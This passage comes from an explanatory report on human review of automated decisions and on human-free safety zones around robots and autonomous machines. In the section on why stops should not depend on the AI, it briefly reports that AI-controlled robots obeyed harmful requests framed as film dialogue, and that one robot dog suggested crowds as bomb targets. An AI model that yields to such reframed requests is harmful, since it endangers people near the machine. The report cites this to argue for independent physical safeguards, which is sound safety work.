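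This is one of the more promising results for any design measure, because the participants were physicians and the comparison was randomized. But the score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching errors and how much from making better use of sound recommendations. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

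A bigger uncertainty is whether the light would work on real errors. The experimenters wrote the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from gaps in its training text, and other models are trained on much of the same text. The light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis and make the physician less careful.

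A warning can help a reviewer catch more errors if its mistakes are unrelated to hers. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well she can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. If her d′ is 1.5 and she gets such a warning with the same d′, her combined d′ can rise to about 2.1. With her threshold at the midpoint, she would catch 86 percent of wrong decisions instead of 77 percent, and override 14 percent of correct ones instead of 23 percent. A warning that only repeats what she already knows would improve neither rate.

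### Second reviewers

A second reviewer can catch errors the first missed, but the result depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Each reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
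| One reviewer | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 420 | 376 | 456 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 180 | 4 | 324 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 324 | 11 | 187 |

Adding a second reviewer makes the results worse if either reviewer can override alone, because false overrides nearly double. A third reviewer more than makes up for this and has to look at only about 612 cases. But if missed errors did far more harm than false overrides, letting either reviewer override alone might be the best rule.

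These figures are optimistic because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose 30 percent of the errors are impossible to spot from the file, and each reviewer catches 86 percent of the rest. Each reviewer still catches about 60 percent of all errors, but two together catch about 69 percent, compared with 84 percent if their mistakes were unrelated.

There is little direct evidence on how many extra automated errors a second reviewer catches. Breast screening has long used two readers, but they look for cancers rather than check a machine's decisions. The MASAI results suggest that adding another person isn't always the best use of money.

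### Workload limits and the power to stop

A limit on daily cases protects the time a reviewer needs to read each file. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades, and they wanted to compare notes with other reviewers. The workshops produced opinions and design ideas but did not measure what share of errors participants caught.

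There is too little evidence on workload to say how many claims or loan files a day are too many. An employer could look for the limit by giving the same staff different caseloads and comparing the share of errors they catch. Without such a test, it could at least time a careful review. If one takes four minutes, a reviewer who does nothing else for six hours can handle 90 cases, so a target of 500 is impossible to meet with careful review.

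Reviewers may also notice that a whole system is failing, which they can't fix by correcting single outputs. If fraud software suddenly flags every customer with a foreign address, an analyst needs the power to halt it, a manager who will act on her warning, and protection if she turns out to be wrong. Otherwise she has to take a personal risk by speaking up for the benefit of customers she never meets.

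Support for this measure comes from cases such as the Polish employment offices, where managers discouraged overrides. No experiment described so far has compared reviewers with and without protected authority. That authority also doesn't help reviewers who haven't noticed a problem. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the AI was failing, so an organisation also needs someone to look at the results of many cases together.

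### Override rates

Organisations can easily count overrides, but the number has no clear meaning by itself. With the symbols from the break-even formula, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes is:

ec + (1 − e)f

Suppose two insurers each make 10,000 decisions, and their clinicians never override a correct one. The first insurer's software makes 100 errors and its clinicians catch 90 percent. The second insurer's software makes 900 errors and its clinicians catch 10 percent. Clinicians at both insurers override 90 decisions, a rate of 0.9 percent, but 10 errors remain at the first insurer and 810 at the second.

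*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI, likewise argues that a high rate of agreement doesn't show when the person was right or how the advice influenced her. Reliance is appropriate only if she can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts accordingly.

Some official guidance nevertheless treats constant agreement by reviewers as a sign that the software is deciding alone. That suspicion is reasonable, but a minimum override rate would be a bad target, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct outputs. Green adds that if policymakers don't trust software unless reviewers override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers. If one clinician overrides 5 percent of similar cases and her colleagues override 0.5 percent, someone should look at those files, bearing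 in mind that she may be the only one reading them properly.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a wrong output that an organisation plants on purpose to see whether reviewers catch it. The established example is threat image projection in airport security, where software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' real bags. The screener then learns from a message either that the threat she flagged was artificial or that she missed one. Supervisors can measure how often she finds threats that she would otherwise almost never see.

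An insurer could do something similar with closed claims whose correct outcome it has already established. It would change the software's finding on some of them, remove signs that the claims are old, and mix them into the clinicians' normal queue. The system must block the results of these test claims so that a planted error that a clinician misses never leads to a refusal letter.

The seeds should include different kinds of error, because a reviewer could be good at spotting incorrect details and poor at spotting omissions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. One plan contained an incorrect step, another lacked a necessary step, and a third had irrelevant steps. A similar test for claims might include one decision based on a misread date and another that overlooks a specialist's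 letter.

Suppose a clinician catches 18 of 30 seeded errors. Her measured catch rate is 60 percent, but with so few cases her true rate could be quite different. A standard 95 percent interval for a proportion p in n cases is the *Wilson interval*:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 30 and z = 1.96, this gives a range of about 42 to 75 percent. To narrow the range to about 5 points either side, the insurer would need around 370 seeded errors. To find out whether a new screen had raised the catch rate from 60 to 75 percent, it would need about 150 for each screen, by the usual statistical standards. A clinician who reviews 100 cases a day, one of them seeded, takes 30 working days to see 30 seeded errors. Pooling the results of several clinicians is faster but can hide one who catches almost nothing.

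The insurer also needs to plant outputs it knows are correct, so that it can measure false overrides. If the clinician wrongly changes 6 of 300 such outputs, her false override rate is 2 percent, with an interval of 0.9 to 4.3 percent. If the software then makes 10,000 decisions and 5 percent are wrong, these results suggest she would fix between 212 and 377 errors and spoil between 87 and 408 correct decisions. So even with 330 known cases, the insurer can't tell whether she would fix more decisions than she spoils.

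Seeding can change the behaviour it measures. Frequent errors make people more alert, as they did the radiologists who read mammograms in a laboratory, so the catch rate may fall if the insurer stops planting errors. The insurer can prevent this by continuing to plant a few. But staff who expect punishment for every missed seed may override anything that looks slightly odd. The results are also reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones.

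### Blind re-review and time per case

Re-review tests how reviewers handle the software's own errors. The organisation takes a random sample of finished cases and gives them to an experienced person who sees neither the software's output nor the first reviewer's decision. If her answer differs from either, a third person settles the case. The organisation then knows which outputs were probably wrong and whether the first reviewer corrected them.

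Re-review is more realistic than seeding but takes much more work when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1 percent, the organisation would have to re-review about 3,000 cases to find 30 errors. With 1,000 cases it would find about 10, and if the first reviewer had corrected six of them, the interval for her catch rate would run from 31 to 83 percent. Re-review can also find types of error that nobody thought to plant, which seeds can't do because they measure the catch rate only for known types.

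Time per case can show that reviews were too short to be real, as with the 1.2 seconds per claim that plaintiffs allege at Cigna. But ten minutes on a case doesn't prove that anyone read it, because a reviewer who knows her employer is timing her can leave the file open while she does something else. Averages also hide differences between cases. A clinician who confirms half of her cases instantly and spends four minutes on each of the rest has the same average as one who spends two minutes on every case.

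Comparing review times within one person's work is more informative. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), explanations led users to take longer when they disagreed with the model. A reviewer who spends the same few seconds on simple cases, complex cases and seeded errors is probably not weighing any of them.

### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor collected many of these measures in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use it to assess their own systems, but it isn't a test of legal compliance. The first part covers any automated system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people.

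It calls for documented roles and a way to escalate problems. Staff should learn the system's limits before they start, practise on known failures, and learn about automation bias. The institution should look for the root causes of failures and reassess its review procedure whenever it updates the system, because reviewers may have learned to look for faults that the new version no longer has.

At least two people should independently check decisions with legal effects or a large impact on someone's rights. The EDPS wants a formal way to resolve disagreements, including a tie-breaker, and a record of how often reviewers agree. It also wants plain-language reasons for decisions, confidence scores, easy appeals, and periodic tests in which staff decide without the system. Those tests could show whether staff are losing the skill to review.

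The second part is for reviewers who can override decisions or suspend a system. They should have a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks while they review, and time to recover after demanding cases. They should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. Override buttons must be easy to reach, and the institution should record and analyse every override.

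The checklist recommends regular "anomaly injections", or deliberately planted errors, as long as they don't harm anyone or make reviewers perform worse. The institution should record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. It should also audit a fixed share of past decisions, such as 10 percent, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An insurer that followed this advice would check its automatic approvals too, which legal requirements for reviewing refusals don't cover.

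The checklist is more practical than the binding rules, but it sets no workload limit or minimum catch rate, so an institution could complete every item while its reviewers miss nine errors in ten. The checklist includes tracking the error detection rate and override frequency, but not false overrides as a separate measure. Some recommendations could also work against each other. Rotating staff between tasks may keep them alert but gives them less time to learn one system's faults, and hiding sensitive data protects privacy but may also remove details that would expose an error.

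EDPS also treats frequent intervention as a sign of bad design. If people constantly have to correct a system to prevent harm, an institution should fix it before using it.

### Green's case for testing review before using it

Green goes further and argues that government agencies shouldn't count on human review until they have shown that it works. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a computer, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all 41 assumed people could correct the software, while most research suggested that people could not do so reliably.

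Green thinks that assumption does harm because agencies can adopt flawed software on the grounds that a person will supposedly catch its errors, then blame that person when she doesn't. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who relied on it.

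Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the software at all. Some uses would be banned. For the others, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how well the software has performed in open, rigorous tests. Because the default assumption would be that review doesn't work, the agency would then have to show that people can oversee the software and make better decisions with it. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, moving on to staff who do the job, and monitoring them once the software is in use.

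The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology.

The case for testing people and software together is strong, because testing either alone doesn't show how well they will work together. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical software, notes that two equally accurate systems may lead to different outcomes for patients, depending on how clinicians use them. But laboratory tests can make human oversight look worse or better than it is in practice. An experiment with members of the public would have left out the records and experience that Allegheny County's staff had, so it might have led the county to reject a tool that its staff could oversee fairly well. Staff who perform well in a one-hour test may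 also become careless after six months.

Waiting for proof can also harm people, because any bad decisions continue while the agency runs its experiments. In the Colorado trial, children whose social workers might see a risk score had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The trial also shows how to avoid this problem, since an agency can introduce software for a random share of cases and measure the harm directly. Green's rule would have to allow such trials, because laboratory experiments can't measure injuries to children.

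A small agency may not be able to afford tests with hundreds of seeded errors, especially if it has to repeat them after every update. Several agencies that use the same software could share the work, although their staff and caseloads may differ too much for one result to apply to all.

Green also claims that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is true of many risk scores, but the maze and route experiments show that some answers are easier to check than to find. He accepts that better design could improve review and calls cognitive forcing a promising example, though the later results make it look less so than it did in 2022. Gaube and colleagues are more optimistic about design. They want organisations to spread oversight across people with different roles, and to judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They agree with Green that effective review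 may be impossible in some settings, so the dispute is partly about what an agency should assume before it has evidence.

Some of Green's objections would remain even if reviewers caught every error. Facial recognition that never misidentified anyone could still let the police track people at a protest, and more reliable review would make the technology easier to defend. A seeded-error test can't show whether the police should have that power, so Green wants the public, as well as the experimenters, to decide.

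## How does a human-free zone protect people?

The measures in the previous section help a person notice when a machine is wrong. Engineers who work with moving machinery first look for ways to keep people away from the hazard, because they try not to depend on anyone noticing. They use warnings for whatever danger remains.

### Why separation ranks above warnings

ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, sets out the order in which designers should reduce risk. First, they should remove the hazard, for instance by choosing a motor too weak to crush a hand. If a hazard remains, they should add guards and protective devices, such as fences and sensors that stop the machine. Last, they should use signs, manuals and training to address any remaining risk.

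Warnings come last because they work only if a person notices and obeys them every time. If a worker walks past a robot arm 50 times a shift, 250 shifts a year, and obeys the warning sign 99.9 percent of the time, she steps into the arm's path about 12 times a year. A fence protects her just as well when she is tired, and although it can fail too, a technician can find a missing panel or a broken switch before anyone gets hurt.

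Warnings are still useful despite the ranking. Nobody can fence off a robot that surveys an entire building site, so *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, 2025) recommends a mixture of measures, including automatic brakes, lower speeds, alarms and daily safety meetings.

In an experiment described in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from Germany's workplace accident insurers, twenty people did assembly work beside a virtual robot with an invisible protective zone around it. They entered the zone less often when an outer area warned them that they were getting close than when they had only a floor marking or no marking. When the zone was box-shaped, they strayed into its corners despite the warning, and in a real cell the robot would have had to stop.

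### A fenced robot cell

Besides a fence and an interlocked gate, many robot cells need an opening where workers load parts. A gate there would slow them down, so the designer can use a *light curtain*, a row of light beams between two posts. Breaking a beam stops the robot. A *laser scanner* can similarly monitor the floor by sweeping a beam at about shin height and measuring the distance to whatever reflects it.

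People can climb through or crawl under widely spaced beams. In *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, allows gaps of at most 400 mm between beams used to detect people walking in. The lowest beam may be at most 200 mm above the floor, down from 300 mm. With the top beam still at 900 mm, a safe arrangement needs at least three beams.

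DGUV tested whether 43 school pupils aged 14 or over could crawl under a detection zone. When the zone was 300 mm above the floor, 41 of them could. Of those 41, 30 could also get under it at 250 mm, but only one could at 200 mm. The standard still allows 300 mm if a risk assessment shows that this is enough.

The gate switch and light curtain send their signals to a *safety controller*, which is separate from the computer that plans the robot's movements. The controller typically reads each device through two circuits and stops the robot if they disagree, so a single broken wire causes an unnecessary stop rather than a missed one. Engineers rate these systems' reliability from *performance level* a to e. Standard industrial robots usually need level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

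The controller can cut power to the motors immediately or after using them to slow the arm. It can also leave the power on after a controlled stop and monitor the arm to make sure it stays still. This makes restarting easier, but protection then depends on the monitoring.

Restarting a machine is dangerous if a technician is still inside the safeguarded space when a colleague closes the gate. ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), requires extra protection against an unexpected restart wherever a person can be completely inside that space. A scanner there could block the restart while it detects someone. Without such a device, the designer must place the reset button where nobody inside can reach it and calculate how far an arm could stretch over, under or through the safeguard.

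Restarting the robot brings back some of the weaknesses of human review, because whoever checks the cell before pressing the button could overlook someone kneeling behind a machine. Many workplaces therefore require everyone who enters to put a personal padlock on the gate or power switch. The robot can't restart until each person has come out and removed their own lock.

### How far away the boundary must be

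For a light curtain or laser scanner, engineers have long calculated the separation distance, S, with this formula:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which the person approaches. T is the total stopping time, from when the sensor detects her until the dangerous movement ends. C is an added distance that allows for how far part of her body can get before the sensor reacts.

For example, a laser scanner might monitor a horizontal field 300 mm above the floor around a robot that stops in 0.5 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1,600 mm per second, a person covers 800 mm in that time. The scanner detects only the person's legs, so the distance must also allow for someone leaning over the field and reaching forward. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 set this allowance at 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the height of the field, or 1,080 mm here. The edge of the field must therefore be at least 1,880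 mm from the hazard (800 + 1,080).

The 2024 edition replaces C with two terms:

S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> is how far a person can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. Z covers other effects, such as measurement error and, on vehicles, worn brakes. According to Leuze's *Parallel approach*, a calculation guide for horizontal fields, D<sub>DS</sub> is now always 1,200 mm for this kind of field. The same robot therefore needs 2,000 mm plus Z. If Z is 100 mm, the boundary must be 220 mm further out than under the old edition.

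The new rule doesn't automatically make every older cell unlawful. Erdorf says manufacturers must apply it to new machines, while companies that use older ones must take the current state of the art into account when they review their risks. He works for a company that sells sensors and advice on placing them, so he has an interest in encouraging upgrades.

An extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the required distance, so worn brakes can make a zone too small without it looking any different. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that T includes the response time of the safety system, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Engineers who measure T must use the longest of ten measurements, because an average would leave too little distance for the slower stops.

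The standard uses a speed of 2,000 mm per second for hands and arms close to a machine. DGUV's virtual-reality experiment supported both this speed and the walking speed. But the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 or over. Someone running at 4,000 mm per second would cover 2,000 mm in half a second and could reach the robot in the example before it stopped, even without leaning forward.

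A sensor that can detect smaller parts of the body allows a smaller zone. DGUV gives an example with a 3D sensor above a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds. If the smallest object the sensor can reliably detect is 70 mm across, it may miss an outstretched arm, and the separation distance is 1,450 mm. At 55 mm, it should detect the arm from the elbow up, and the distance falls to 973 mm. A sensor that detects only objects at least 200 mm across needs 1,580 mm, just 130 mm more than the 70 mm sensor.

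A solid fence can stand much closer to the robot than any of these boundaries because nobody can walk through it. The designer mainly has to stop people from reaching over it or through gaps. But if a gate in the fence opens while the robot is still slowing down, someone can walk in as easily as through a light curtain. So the designer can place the gate farther away or add *guard locking*, which keeps the gate shut until the robot has stopped.

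### A zone that moves with the robot

A fixed boundary has to allow for every position the robot might reach. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors instead measure the distance between the person and the robot, and the robot slows or stops as the distance shrinks. The protective distance must then include the robot's own movement towards the person:

S = v<sub>h</sub>(t<sub>r</sub> + t<sub>s</sub>) + v<sub>r</sub>t<sub>r</sub> + ½v<sub>r</sub>t<sub>s</sub> + C + Z

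Here v<sub>h</sub> and v<sub>r</sub> are the speeds of the person and the robot, t<sub>r</sub> is the time before the robot starts to brake, and t<sub>s</sub> is the braking time. The formula assumes that the robot brakes evenly, so its average speed while braking is half its original speed, which gives the factor of ½.

The table compares a robot moving at 1,000 mm per second with the same robot moving at 250 mm per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then 0.4 seconds to brake from the higher speed or 0.1 seconds from the lower one. The allowances for reach and measurement uncertainty are the same in both cases.

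| Part of the distance | Robot at 1,000 mm/s | Robot at 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 800 mm | 320 mm |
| Robot's travel before braking | 100 mm | 25 mm |
| Braking distance | 200 mm | 13 mm |
| Reach before detection | 850 mm | 850 mm |
| Measurement uncertainty | 100 mm | 100 mm |
| Total | 2,050 mm | 1,308 mm |

Slowing the robot down shortens the required distance by 742 mm, of which 480 mm comes from giving the person less time to walk before the robot stops. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a similar formula, which Pilz sets out. The formula also allows for a robot that is still speeding up when the sensor detects someone.

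Leaving terms out of the distance calculation can make a zone look safer than it is. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) calculated a distance of about 800 mm for a small robot arm. It treated measurement uncertainty as negligible and left out the allowance for reach because of how the camera was mounted. But the camera looked down from the ceiling and the software detected people's heads, so a hand could have been well ahead of the detected position. Adding the 850 mm that DGUV uses for an outstretched arm would roughly double the distance.

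They also measured the stop zone's 800 mm from the robot's base. With its gripper, the arm could extend about 663 mm, which left only 137 mm between its tip and the edge of the zone. A person walks that far in 86 milliseconds. The researchers point out that this is longer than the robot's reaction time of 28 milliseconds, but the robot then needed another 400 milliseconds to stop. In the worst case, a person could reach the arm while it was still moving. This was less likely in the task they tested, because the arm never extended fully.

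### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, got a new edition in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell and the robot's task. According to BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British publication of Part 2, European countries have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

The new edition specifies more of what a robot's safety system must do. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in 2011. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists further changes, including a division of robots into two classes and rules on cybersecurity. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, describes the first class as very weak robots that pose no significant danger and usually need only performance level b. Most industrial robots fall into the other class. Cybersecurity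 matters because software sets many protective-zone boundaries, so an intruder who changed the settings could make a zone too small without touching the robot.

The standard also includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification for robots that work with people. Besides speed and separation monitoring, the specification covered *power and force limiting*, which allows a robot to touch a person if the contact stays below limits for pain and injury. A robot that met those limits throughout its task might not need a human-free zone.

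According to the automation company IDEC, the standard has replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The change makes sense because a lightweight arm may be safe to work beside when it moves cardboard boxes but not when it holds a knife.

Some researchers doubt that the rules on contact are strict enough. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, examined a mode in the final draft of Part 2 that counted any contact as safe if the robot moved at less than 250 mm per second. They cite measurements showing that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed. Being trapped against a table is also much more dangerous than being pushed away. In experiments they describe, serious skin injuries needed impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body could move freely than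 when it was trapped.

### Why the stop should not depend on the AI

A robot that plans its own movements can plan dangerous ones. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests on robots controlled by the kind of AI model used in chatbots. The robots refused direct commands to do things such as hit someone, but obeyed harmful requests presented as dialogue for a film. One robot dog picked out crowds as good places for a bomb. The article gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often such requests work.

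Barez concludes that safety should not depend on the AI being right. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake. The argument also applies when nobody is trying to trick the robot. If the planning software fails to recognise a person in a camera image, it may send the arm through the place where she is standing. An automatic stop that uses the same software and image will probably miss her as well.

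Suppose the planner overlooks a person once in 1,000 approaches, and a separate stopping system fails once in 100,000. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on the same approach once in 100 million. But if the stopping system relies on the same faulty recognition as the planner, both can fail as often as once in 1,000 approaches.

Thumm and colleagues built a safety program that checks a planner's movements without relying on how the planner chose them. In each control cycle, the program takes the next short movement and adds a braking manoeuvre to it. It then calculates everywhere the robot and a nearby person could reach in that time. If they could collide too hard, the program rejects the movement and carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. An AI can therefore suggest any movement, but the robot makes only those from which it can still stop safely or slow down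 enough.

This removes the need to trust the planner, but the program still needs the person's position to within a known margin of error. The researchers used a motion-tracking system for this. If the tracking fails badly, the program can calculate correctly from the wrong position.

Learned detectors are especially worrying because they can miss people in ordinary conditions. In a 900-frame test by Amaya-Mejía and colleagues, the system correctly placed people in the stop zone 91.5 percent of the time. A miss in one frame might delay the stop only slightly, since the system checks again in the next frame. But an unusual posture or poor lighting could last across frames and cause several misses in a row.

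Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, did use a neural network to trigger the stop. Their robot soldered cables to electric motors on a working production line without a fence. The network detected obstacles using measurements from a laser sensor that scanned the robot's surroundings. The robot slowed down for obstacles in an outer zone and stopped for those in an inner zone. The robot produced 108 motors in about five hours.

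That is a useful demonstration of production, but it is far too short to test the stop. Even if the network made no dangerous mistakes in five hours, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate would be about one every two hours. To show by testing alone that the rate was below one per million hours, the researchers would need about three million hours without a dangerous mistake. Conventional safety devices don't get that much testing either, but engineers can estimate their reliability from the known failure rates of simple parts and from built-in checks. That is much harder to do for a neural network.

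### Mines, warehouses, ports and farms

A robot arm bolted to the floor endangers people within its reach, but a driverless truck can endanger people anywhere on a site. The proposal for the EU's new Machinery Regulation would require autonomous mobile machines either to work in an enclosed zone or to have devices that detect people and obstacles nearby, according to *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*, by Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues.

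Large surface mines rely heavily on controlled areas. ISO 17757, the standard for autonomous mining and earth-moving machines, uses the term *autonomous operating zone* for an area where machines may drive themselves. Western Australia, where mining companies run large fleets of driverless haul trucks, has its own code of practice. Both documents treat access control as a central safeguard. A mine might mark the zone with earth banks and signs, put a barrier at each entrance, and allow people to enter only with permission from the control room.

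Staff sometimes have to drive into the zone, for example to repair a road. Their vehicle carries a device that reports its position, and the driverless trucks slow down, stop or keep away. A vehicle without a working device needs an escort, or the control room has to stop the trucks in that area. The driver may also have a button that stops nearby trucks by radio. For people on foot, the mine can close part of the zone to trucks.

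The distances are far greater than in a factory. A truck driving at 50 km/h that takes one second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second travels about 62 metres before it stops. If a pickup truck drives towards it at the same speed without braking, the pickup covers another 110 metres in that time. The system must therefore act while they are more than 170 metres apart, not counting any margin for errors in either position. On a bend or behind a hill, the truck's own sensors could detect the pickup too late.

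Position reports can also stop arriving. Saffre and colleagues simulated a system that responded by extending the protected area to every place a pedestrian might have reached since the last report. The area shrank again when a new report arrived. They also considered letting robots enter places where a person was unlikely to be, but advised against this for now because it gives less protection. Central tracking also can't detect a fallen rock, which has no location device, so the trucks need their own sensors too.

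A warehouse usually can't keep everyone out, since people and driverless trucks share many of the same aisles. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, divides the floor according to how people are protected:

- In an operating zone, people can walk near the trucks, which must detect them and stop. There must also be room to step aside, usually about half a metre on each side of the route.
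- An operating hazard zone has too little room or other extra dangers, so the trucks must slow down and give warnings.
- A restricted zone is open only to authorised people.
- A confined zone has a fence and interlocked entrances, so trucks can work there without having to detect people.

Belzile and colleagues distinguish vehicles that follow fixed routes from mobile robots that steer around obstacles. Workers can learn where a fixed-route vehicle will go, and the employer can mark its route on the floor. A mobile robot may use any aisle it can enter, and it may turn towards someone while avoiding something else, so the employer has to check the clearance along every path it could take.

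An automated container terminal is more like a very large robot cell, with a fence around the area where driverless vehicles and cranes move containers. The control system closes a section before technicians go in. Lorry drivers are harder to keep out because they bring containers to the edge of this area. At some terminals, a driver has to leave the cab, stand in a protected booth and press a button before the crane lowers a container onto the lorry.

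Farms have the least control over who comes in. Map coordinates can keep a tractor inside its field, and the farmer can put up signs and close gates to keep people out. The tractor still needs to detect anyone who ignores the signs and gates or comes across the neighbouring field. The 2024 edition of ISO 18497, the standard for automated farm machinery, has four parts, including one on autonomous operating zones and one on systems that protect people and obstacles from the machine.

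People are difficult to detect outdoors. Saffre and colleagues note that uneven ground tilts sensors, dust and darkness reduce what they can detect, and a person lying down may go unnoticed. Part of a machine, such as a boom, can also extend beyond the area its sensors cover. Tall crops can hide someone until the tractor is close. Children may also be present, and can be shorter and less predictable than the people aged 14 or over for whom ISO 13855 was written.

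### What zones cost

Human-free zones take up floor space. A robot arm that can reach 1 metre in every direction covers about 3 square metres. Adding the 1,880 mm separation distance from the earlier example increases that to about 26 square metres. In a crowded factory, the extra space could otherwise hold another machine.

Zones also reduce output when people enter them, and sometimes when nobody does. Saffre and colleagues simulated two rules for robots crossing an area that people also used. Under the first, robots always drove at half speed in a corridor that took up half the width of the area, so even a robot that never met anyone needed 48 time steps to cross instead of 32. Under the second, robots could drive at full speed but had to stay out of a small zone that moved with each pedestrian. The second rule adds little time when few people are around, but the system must track everyone's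 position.

The soldering robot tested by Kim and colleagues shared its workspace with people. It took 159 seconds per motor when nothing interrupted it, but about 172 seconds on average over the whole run. The extra 8 percent is only a rough guide to how much the zones slow the work, because it includes pauses for loading materials as well as safety stops.

A smaller zone can sometimes let a robot get more done. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* that a large zone lets the robot move fast but causes many stops as people walk past. A small zone causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly so that it can still stop in time. For instance, a robot that stops 20 times an hour for 15 seconds each time loses five minutes. If a smaller zone causes only five stops but makes the robot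 5 percent slower, it loses four minutes and 15 seconds.

To find a better balance, the researchers used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts in two working factories. Their software replayed those movements against different possible zones. For each zone, it counted how often the robot would have stopped and calculated the highest speed at which the robot could still stop in time. In one cell, this reduced the recommended separation distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity in the two cells rose by 9 percent on average.

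The method uses people's habits to choose among zones that already meet the safety formula, so the robot still has time to stop if a visitor walks where workers never go. The camera has no control over the robot. A safety engineer must review each proposal and include it in a new risk assessment, so a camera error leads to a poor suggestion but doesn't disable the protection. The 9 percent gain comes from only two cells, and confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from publishing all the data. Other changes in the factories could explain some of the gain.

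Bajrami and colleagues could not persuade any other companies to join. Employers worried about recording their staff, and even the two participants were reluctant to change a safety system that had already passed its acceptance tests. In a survey the researchers cite, only 32 percent of German companies that install robots thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. Many zones may therefore stay larger than they need to be. DGUV warns that people have a reason to bypass zones that get in the way of work.

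## When do human-free zones fail?

A human-free zone protects people only while they stay out of it or the machine inside stays stopped. Many investigated accidents began when someone entered the zone to fix a problem.

### Entering to fix a fault

In July 1984 a hydraulic robot at a US die-casting plant crushed a 34-year-old operator against a fixed "safety pole". He had 15 years' experience, and many people considered him one of the most adept operators of the plant's two robots (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986, *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*). He had gone inside the safeguard around the robot without shutting off the power. The US public-health agency CDC (1985) concluded that the safeguard was probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry. Neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have realised that the back of the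 robot could trap someone against the pole.

Later deaths followed a similar pattern. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in the national census of fatal work injuries. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases and mobile in seven. In 32 cases, it hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, 12 of which involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

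The standard protection for such work is *lockout*, which isolates a machine from its sources of energy. The worker shuts the machine down, disconnects each source and puts her own padlock on each switch or valve. She then releases any stored energy, for example by draining hydraulic pressure or lowering a raised arm, and tries to start the machine to check that it can't move. Opening an interlocked gate may only stop the arm, leaving the energy supply connected and the hydraulics under pressure.

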